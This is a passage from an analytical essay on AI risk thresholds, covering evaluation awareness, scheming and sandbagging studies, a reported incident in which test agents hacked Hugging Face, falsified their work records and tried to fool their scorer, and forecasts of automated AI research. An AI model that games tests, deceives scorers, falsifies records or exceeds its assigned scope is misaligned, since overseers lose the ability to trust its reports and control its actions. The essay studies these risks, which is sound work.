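A system can also behave differently in tests and in real use without understanding either. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how quickly simulated organisms copied themselves. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying in the test environment and resume outside it. When Ofria randomised the test inputs to make them hard to detect,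 the organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up copying, which let some of them pass the test.

Those organisms had no model of Ofria or his intentions, so a test can give misleading results even when a system has no strategic awareness. But evolution had to find each trick by trial and error over many generations. A system with strategic awareness could work out a response the first time it met a new kind of test.

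Strategic awareness, in Carlsmith's sense, doesn't depend on consciousness. He asks only whether a system plans with the relevant models, or does something close enough that the difference wouldn't affect predictions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) likewise says it doesn't use "aware" in any philosophically loaded sense. It focuses on how a model's behaviour depends on the context in which people measure it.

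### Why passing a test can stop being good evidence

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model will misuse its access to the company's computers. The developer gives the model a hundred tasks that offer a chance to do so, and the model behaves well every time. If the model cannot tell tests from ordinary work, this is decent evidence that it will behave well at work. As long as the tests resembled the work, whatever would make it misbehave there would probably have made it misbehave in some of the tests.

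Now suppose the model has strategic awareness and an objective the developer would not approve of. It can work out that developers deploy models that pass and retrain or scrap models that fail. Deployment would give it more influence to use towards its objective, so it has a reason to pass. A model with good aims would also pass, so the developer sees a hundred good results in both cases and can no longer use them to tell the two models apart. After deployment, the model with bad aims has a reason to keep behaving well only until it could succeed by behaving badly. Nick Bostrom called this change in behaviour a "treacherous turn" in 2014.

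Carlsmith thinks very few familiar technologies pose this difficulty. Planes and nuclear plants are dangerous and complicated, but they don't try to appear safer than they are. The closest comparison may be computer security, where defenders have to anticipate an intelligent opponent.

Besides strategic awareness, the argument requires the system to have a bad objective that extends far enough into the future for the system to gain by waiting. Carlsmith notes that a system with only short-term aims has much less reason to deceive anyone, though a very capable one could do a lot of harm in a short time. The system must also be better at deceiving people than they are at detecting deception. A strategically aware system with good aims would not pose this danger, but its developer would have trouble showing that from its behaviour alone.

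A model that misbehaves under observation has revealed a problem whether or not it knew it was being watched, so only good results lose their value. Carlsmith expects misaligned systems, other things being equal, to make fewer mistakes that get them caught as they become better at predicting the consequences of their actions. A decline in misbehaviour from one model to the next could therefore mean that safety training is working, or that it is failing and the models have become more careful. Carlsmith adds that people's methods of detection may also improve.

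### A gradual ability with an abrupt effect

Carlsmith says that strategic awareness "comes in degrees" and doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. One might infer that test results also lose their value gradually, with no particular stage at which developers need to worry.

A simple calculation suggests that tests can lose most of their value abruptly as a model gets steadily better at recognising them. Imagine a model with bad aims that behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly whenever it doesn't. Its developer runs twenty independent tests. If the model recognises half of all tests, it has about a one in a million chance of passing all twenty. At 90% recognition the chance is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. Most of the loss in the tests' value therefore happens above 90% recognition.

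The figures only illustrate the pattern, because real tests aren't independent and a model may be detected in other ways. They also show that the developer has some control over where the threshold lies. With two hundred tests instead of twenty, the model that recognises 99% of them has only a 13% chance of passing them all.

A cautious model might not need to recognise tests so accurately, because it could behave well whenever it suspected one. That would make it harder to catch, but it would also behave well in much of its real work. People can encourage this good behaviour by making tests and real work look alike, and AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments for this purpose. But Carlsmith notes that deployment usually does give a system more influence over the world, and that a sufficiently sophisticated system might recognise that difference however realistic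 the tests look.

### What researchers have measured

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to show that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They argued that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to do this, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. This approach avoids the harder task of proving that a model's aims are good, since a model that cannot scheme successfully does not pose this danger, whatever its aims.

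Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) praises the argument's clarity and the decision to publish the tests, but finds the evidence too weak for the conclusion. The situational awareness tests moderately support the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably show the specific behaviours tested, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment. The stealth tests have the same weakness. The reviewers also object that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could.

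The reviewers also question the threshold. The sources DeepMind cited support calling situational awareness a "graded and safety-relevant capability", but not treating a "basic" level as the right minimum for severe harm. The reviewers also do not accept that severe harm requires expert stealth. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone having to hide anything. Because that was an accident, it is little evidence of how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need, but it shows that a single change can do enormous damage when ordinary checks fail.

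Evaluation awareness is easier to measure. Needham and colleagues (2025) studied it using fixed transcripts, some of which came from models other than the one they were testing. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses fresh test transcripts collected from each model. It has 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and models have to say which is which. The most capable models do this well above chance.

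A model that can answer that question doesn't necessarily consider it without being asked. One way to find out is to check whether the model's internal activity differs between evaluations and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for several models with a few hundred prompts, and a simple linear test could separate the two in every model, whatever its size or design. However, across six models with 3,000 samples each, more than 93.9% of the samples contained no stated awareness of a test. Developers who only read what a model writes may therefore miss most of what it has detected, although an internal signal doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

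Larger models also seem to recognise tests differently. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that, among small language models, the larger ones rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context. The study asked models to explain step by step why they thought a prompt was a test, then sorted the explanations by the kind of clue. A model that relies on format might notice that a question looks like a textbook exercise, which a developer can fix by rewriting the question. Disguising a test from a model that relies on context takes far more work, because the developer has to create a believable situation.

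Recent figures for commercial models come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. *The Evaluation Differential* cites internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding behaviour. The rate in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude was under 1%, which suggests that the signal tracks tests rather than appearing at random. In one alignment evaluation, roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts included a remark that it might be in a test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 made such remarks "significantly" more often than earlier models, even though it did better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment.

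A 2025 experiment shows why such combinations are hard to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained models not to scheme. Covert behaviour became less common, but the models' situational awareness increased. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests rather than from better aims.

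This uncertainty already affects how people assess new models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong critique, argues that readers should judge Anthropic's "very low" estimate of alignment risk in light of evaluation awareness and other problems with the tests, but it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. *GPT-6 Astra*, another LessWrong commentary, goes further and questions whether some of the better behaviour OpenAI reported for that model is good news or a warning sign.

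All of these studies measure parts of strategic awareness rather than the whole. A model could recognise every test it took without any view about how deployment would affect it. But the studies do show that people can no longer assume the most capable models are unable to tell a test from real use.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited investigators from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About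 700 of them took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. They believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked. They often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them.

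The agents clearly had situational awareness. They knew they were taking a test, formed a theory of how it worked and planned around that theory for days. Some of their reasoning also resembled, on a small scale, what Carlsmith worries about, which is seeking power as a means to an end. METR used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as interested more broadly in obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials. METR had no time to check the classifications in detail, but if they are roughly right, many agents sought access partly because it might be useful later.

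But this falls short of strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests they had thought through what lasting power over people would do for them. Many had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help. They were also wrong about the test. OpenAI wasn't checking their records in the way they feared and would have accepted answers they already had. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but very rarely about hiding from humans, and they left their plans in written reasoning that investigators could later read. METR cautions that its searches may have missed cases, and it didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

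The incident was not a treacherous turn either, since the agents misbehaved during a test, which revealed a problem. But they also harmed a real company, so the test was no longer separate from deployment. Carlsmith had described this possibility as "unintentional deployment", in which a system escapes its test environment and gains influence that nobody meant to give it.

About 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. These were small trials of a technique the agents meant to use on the automated scorer, but they altered the same records that human investigators were reading. AI systems can therefore damage the evidence people rely on before those systems have any plan to deceive them.

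### What a list of completed tasks would miss

A growing list of tasks that AI can do could include some of the abilities involved in strategic awareness. *EvalDetectBench* already measures how well models tell evaluations from real use, and someone could write another test on the effects of gaining computing power or resisting shutdown. These would appear on the list as two more achievements alongside coding and translation, and the list wouldn't show that a higher score on recognizing tests makes a model's safety results less reliable.

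The list would also leave out whether a system uses what it knows. A model that can explain why power is useful might complete the same tasks as a model that plans on that basis. If the second model had bad aims, it might deliberately fail tests that would expose its abilities, and the list would then understate progress.

People can still record the change if they attach it to the evidence instead of treating it as another task. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit called TRACE, which examines whether a model may have recognised a test and then narrows the safety claim its developer can make from the result. A developer might then have to report that a model behaved well in tests it probably recognised, and that its behaviour in situations it takes to be real remains uncertain. A smooth curve of rising scores doesn't show that qualification unless someone adds it.

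## Automated AI research as a threshold

Even Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of recursive self-improvement. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the feedback would work through labour. AI systems that become better and faster at AI research would add to the workforce that builds their successors. The paper notes that earlier technologies had feedback loops too. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design software, but human engineers still did much of the design work, which limited the speedup. Whether AI research differs depends on how much of the work AI takes over and how hard each further improvement is to find.

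### From coding help to full automation

AI can help with AI research long before it can do the research alone. At the low end, it completes a programmer's lines of code. At the next level, it writes a working program from a written request, and above that, it runs experiments that a person has chosen. At the top, it decides what to try, interprets the results and builds its own successor without human labour.

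The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses the term "automated coder" for AI that could do all the coding at a leading AI company and replace its entire coding staff. People would still decide what to build and which results to believe. The group treats the automation of all research as a separate, later milestone.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, grades AI by its effect on research labour. A system reaches the threefold level if it is as useful to an AI company as having its staff work three times as fast. This scale suits jagged AI, because a system that excels at some tasks can reach a level even if it is useless at others.

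OpenAI and Anthropic have put thresholds for automated AI research into their safety frameworks, the published rules that link dangerous abilities to safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two. AI reaches the "High" level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level when it can recursively improve itself, as shown by either an agent that is better than human research scientists or several months of producing new model generations in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

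Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold that AI can reach in two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to become twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the work. The second way also requires that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to bring further acceleration.

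| Milestone | What it measures | What has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's High level | Help for each researcher | AI equals a strong engineering assistant for everyone |
| Automated coder | One kind of work | AI can do all of a leading company's coding |
| Greenblatt's levels | Research labour | AI is worth a given speed-up of the staff |
| Anthropic, by pace | Progress in AI | A year brings two years' progress, plausibly through automation |
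| Anthropic, by replacement | Research jobs | AI can replace the whole research staff at up to five times the cost |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Skill or pace | AI outdoes research scientists, or the pace is five times that of 2024 for months |

Some of these milestones concern how much work people get done, while others concern how fast AI improves. Anthropic's policy says that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, because researchers are only one of the inputs. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain, so a year at double that rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

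Anthropic added this clarification in April 2026, after readers noticed that its earlier wording could mean either kind of doubling. The threshold itself had changed before then. In March 2025 the company had two levels, according to text quoted by AI for Less Suffering, and the lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Anthropic has dropped that level from its current policy, though it concedes there that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

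OpenAI's fivefold threshold is much higher than Anthropic's twofold one. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on GreaterWrong, calculates that seven months at five times the old speed could produce about three years' worth of progress before OpenAI's pace test was met. The critique also objects that OpenAI never defines a "generational" improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked danger for which GPT-5.5's safety report listed no external evaluators. These are serious weaknesses, although the other sign, a superhuman research agent, might appear earlier. The critique proposes that OpenAI halt once its models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. That threshold would be clearer, but somebody would have to build and check a large set of two-month tasks. OpenAI may change its thresholds anyway.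 In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

### How bottlenecks limit the speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI takes over the work that used to fill 80 of them and does it ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times as fast as before. The general formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, is

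speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

where a is the share of the work that AI does and s is how many times faster AI does it. If AI does its share instantly, a/s disappears and the speed-up is 1/(1 − a).

| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
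| 100% | 10 | No limit |

If AI does its share of the work instantly, automating the first half only doubles the pace of research, while going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies it by ten. These late gains are much smaller if AI is only ten times as fast as people, because the AI's own working time becomes the main delay. Automating the last 1% then hardly matters.

The formula assumes that the share a is a share of the time the work used to take, which can differ a lot from a share of the tasks on a list. It also assumes that the steps follow one another and that people do their part at the old pace. It leaves out extra time spent checking what the AI produced, which would reduce the speed-up, and changes in research plans to use more of what AI now does quickly, which would increase it. The formula also covers only the time a fixed piece of research takes, and twice as much research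 may bring less than twice as much progress.

Time spent waiting for experiments also limits how much AI can speed up research. If a tenth of a project's time goes to experiments that AI cannot shorten, even an unlimited number of instant AI researchers could make the project at most ten times as fast.

### When improvement speeds up further improvement

If AI did all the research, human working time would no longer limit the pace. Progress might still slow down, because the easy improvements usually come first. Whether it does depends on a number researchers call r.

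Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. Let A be software efficiency and E the total research effort that has gone into improving it so far. Suppose that, in suitable units,

A = E^r

Each doubling of total effort then doubles efficiency r times. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or run them twice as fast, so research effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A:

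dE/dt = cA = cE^r

where c is a constant. The growth rate of efficiency follows from these two equations:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = rcE^(r − 1)

Total effort E can only rise. If r is below 1, the exponent r − 1 is negative and the growth rate falls, so AI keeps improving but more and more slowly. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and efficiency grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising.

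Small differences in r matter a great deal over time. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 35% longer if r is 0.7 and 11% shorter if r is 1.2. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes about two. At that value of r, the equation also gives infinite efficiency at a definite date, so in reality something must stop the process before then.

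Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue from past research that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. Davidson's central estimate of r in 2025 was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, automated research would soon slow down, while at 3.6 each doubling would take about 40% less time than the last.

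*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reports similar uncertainty in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, with much of the probability above it. The post objects that the measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect. Because companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, it is also hard to tell how much progress the researchers would have made without the chips.

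*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a related set of simulations, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. It then holds computing power constant, including the power available for experiments. On those assumptions, software would have to improve twice as fast as before to keep AI progressing at its old overall pace.

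Eth and Davidson discuss two other bottlenecks. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. They think workarounds may exist, since better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power needed for both. An automated research team could use such savings to run more experiments on the same chips. This is plausible, but some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers may not find out without a large, slow experiment. Nobody has yet seen a fully automated research team try to get around this problem.

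*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the feedback more generally. It follows each loop from better AI to more research and back to better AI, and uses an elasticity for every link, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If AI that is 1% better yields 0.5% more research, and 1% more research makes AI 0.8% better, the product of the two elasticities is 0.4. A 1% improvement then leads to a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and the gains fade. The acceleration sustains itself only if each round of gains is at least as large as the one before. From a rough calculation in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loops were not yet strong enough for this but seemed to be strengthening.

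A loop can be too weak to sustain itself and still speed up progress considerably. In a simple model, added chips and staff drive progress steadily from outside the loop, and feedback multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − p), where p is the strength of the loop. AI improves twice as fast as it would without the loop if p is 0.5, and ten times as fast if p is 0.9. As p approaches 1, the pace grows without limit.

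*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that AI progress starts to amplify itself when an improvement in AI's research ability raises later productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work, "not when it reaches a particular level of intelligence". The same model could therefore be past the threshold in a company with plenty of chips for experiments but not in a company without them. The paper adds that current tests measure parts of this feedback loop but don't show how much an improvement in AI's research ability speeds up later development.

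### What the companies report about their own research

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. It also says Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the second figure.

Neither percentage is the a in the bottleneck formula. Suppose writing code used to take half of the researchers' time and Claude now does 80% of it instantly. Then a is 40%, and research goes at most 1.7 times as fast. Using 26% as a would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times, but that ignores Claude's help with work that people lead. Lines of code are a particularly poor measure of time saved, because AI can write code that nobody would have paid a person to write.

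In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. Taken literally, this makes OpenAI's research workforce four times as large. It doesn't show that the agents' work is as difficult as the researchers', or that research moves four times as fast.

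All these figures come from the companies, which have reasons both to impress investors and to avoid alarming regulators. Their employees' impressions aren't a reliable check. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20% faster.

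### Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

The best evidence on whether AI research has sped up concerns Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace, because outsiders have been able to examine some of the data. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered a speed-up above two times plausible. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report published with the model) estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and did not report a sustained doubling.

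METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is newer and more independent. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

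METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

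When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration was only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The words "well-specified tasks" are an important qualification. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones because AI might improve at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. Progress on tests with clear right answers could therefore double in speed while progress in judging which research is worth doing is slower.

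METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that people still controlled the research and used the models largely as assistants, though METR saw signs that AI working entirely on its own would soon contribute more.

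Employees reported a far larger effect. Those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If accurate, that figure could still be consistent with the slower overall acceleration. Under the bottleneck formula, making about half of all research work 12 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged would speed up the whole by a factor of 1.9. METR took the figure from informal Slack polls and interviews, so the employees may also have overestimated the effect.

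Anthropic hasn't said that it has reached its threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the company's filing for its stock market launch, which says it "may imminently meet" the condition. Cotra concludes from METR's report and the wording of the policy that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

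Her reading fits the text of the policy fairly well. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7. But Anthropic requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. METR's comparison may also understate the acceleration, because its 2025 baseline already includes some help from AI. However, 1.9 is slightly below two, the confidence interval begins at 1.5, and the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic.

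Cotra also says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling of the pace cannot show that the acceleration will compound. AI might have sped up research by taking over more of the work, with each further gain harder to find. Distinguishing this from a self-sustaining loop would require data on bottlenecks and diminishing returns. METR reported no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the blogger thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and diminishing returns.

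METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, said it was hard to know by exactly how much, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements. The estimate of about two is the best available, but the public has to take much of it on trust.

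In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls for legal "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Each generation would then include a delay that AI could not shorten. If a company could build a new generation in four weeks, a 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to about three months. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which would stretch the same cycle to six weeks.

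### What a share of automated tasks can hide

A chart of the share of research tasks that AI can do would exaggerate the early changes. A rise from zero to 50% would look dramatic, but it would at most double the pace of research, and by less if people had to check the results. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. Three months later, the company said publicly that its research was not yet going twice as fast.

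Near the top, the same chart would make large changes look small. If one company raised its automated share from 40% to 80% in a year while another went from 98% to 99%, the first would have the steeper line. But if AI does its part instantly, the first company's maximum speed-up rises from 1.7 times to 5 times, while the second's rises from 50 times to 100 times because the share of work left to automate has halved.

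Automating the last few percent of research also determines whether feedback can continue. As long as people must do 10% of the work at their old pace, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes. Once AI does everything, that limit disappears, and the outcome depends on r and the supply of chips. But there is no sharp line between 99% and 100%. A company that had automated 99% of its research could accelerate for a long time before the remaining human work stopped it. And if r were below 1, full automation might bring a burst of progress that gradually slowed.

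Partial automation can also matter a great deal. In the same May 2026 review, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that there could be a substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. Six months later, METR concluded that an acceleration like this had probably happened while people were still in charge of the work. Thezvi says that METR's team had not expected this, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

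Public scores can also fail to show the change. Thezvi notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration became clear only when METR added the unreleased models that Anthropic's researchers were already using. A government that wanted to know how close a company was to fully automated research would need access to the company's unreleased models. It would also need a record of which work people still did, how long it took them, and how much of the remaining time was spent waiting for experiments.

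## Whether the word "AGI" points to these thresholds

A government could find out how much of a company's research still depends on people without deciding whether the company's AI counts as AGI. It could also ask whether a model helps people make weapons, or how many workers an AI population needs to keep running. This casts doubt on the worry's second premise, that using the word "AGI" keeps people's attention on such capabilities.

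### Human level as a stand-in

Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people. But human level matters to arguments about AI risk only as a proxy. It is easier to think about than the capabilities people worry about, such as whether AI can help someone make a pathogen, take over AI research or win a struggle for power. A system might do any of these while failing at many things that people find easy.

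Game-playing programs have beaten champions despite lacking abilities that strong human players have. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second, though Kasparov almost certainly had a better feel for a position. Go programs that could beat the best human players later turned out to have a weakness that most club players would avoid. In 2023 a strong amateur repeatedly beat one of them by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a danger it failed to detect. Someone who had studied only human players might have thought that a machine would need good intuition, and no such blind spot, to beat champions.

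AI research might allow a similar substitution. Good researchers have taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying. With enough chips, a system without taste might instead try every promising idea at once and keep the ones that worked. An AI's failure at a human skill is therefore reassuring only if the danger depends on that skill and nothing else can replace it.

Human level also becomes a worse proxy for a threshold as the threshold gets closer. Suppose AI reaches human level at four abilities in 2025, 2027, 2029 and 2038, and some kind of attack requires only the first three. The attack becomes possible in 2029, but AI doesn't match people at everything until 2038. Using human level as a proxy therefore always puts the danger nine years too late, and those nine years become a larger share of the time left as 2029 approaches. A forecaster in 1990 would have expected the danger in 48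 years instead of 39, which would hardly have mattered. In 2028, the same forecaster would expect it in ten years instead of one.

A definition of AGI that requires every human ability can never give early warning of a danger that needs only some of them. It can also give a false alarm, because some dangers may require more than human ability. For example, self-sufficient AI might need scientific discoveries that no human has made. An AI researcher exactly as good, fast and expensive as a person would speed up research only as much as one extra employee would.

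In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also describe AGI as a family of related concepts rather than a single threshold, and warn that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI on any definition. One of the eight definitions they collect is recursive self-improvement, so a few speakers do use "AGI" to name one of the thresholds, but their listeners would have to know which definition they meant.

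### Google DeepMind's levels

Some researchers have tried to refine the term "AGI" instead of dropping it. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI to replace the single threshold. They wanted a "common language to compare models, assess risks, and measure progress", according to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024).

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out principles drawn from nine earlier definitions and case studies. Under these principles, a system is judged by what it can do, regardless of how it does it or whether it is conscious. The tasks should be ones people value in the real world, and a general system must also be able to learn new skills. The system doesn't have to be in use, because legal or ethical concerns might keep a capable system off the market.

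The scheme rates depth and breadth separately. For depth, an "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. For breadth, a system is either narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table, in which Deep Blue and AlphaGo are narrow Virtuoso systems.

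Dividing AGI into levels improves on a yes-or-no question. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare the approach to the standard levels of driving automation, and note that each level can come with its own tests, new risks and changes in how people work with AI. A regulator could prepare for one level before the next arrived.

A general system's level depends on how well it does across most tasks, while a danger may depend on just one. A model that is worse than the median skilled adult at most things but hacks as well as the top 1% of professionals would be only Emerging as a general system, the same level as a chatbot that couldn't hack at all. An evaluator could rate the model's hacking separately, but that rating would then show the danger without the word "AGI".

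Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise the scheme for treating breadth as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose several levels of generality, one of which requires an agent to succeed in most human cognitive domains. These levels describe uneven systems better, but they still depend on how many domains an agent has mastered, not which ones. Google DeepMind has since moved towards more detail too, and Burnell and colleagues call the scheme's levels a first step.

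### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to define AGI precisely, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. They take ten broad abilities from the theory, count each as 10% of the total score, and measure them by adapting tests that psychologists use on people.

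| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

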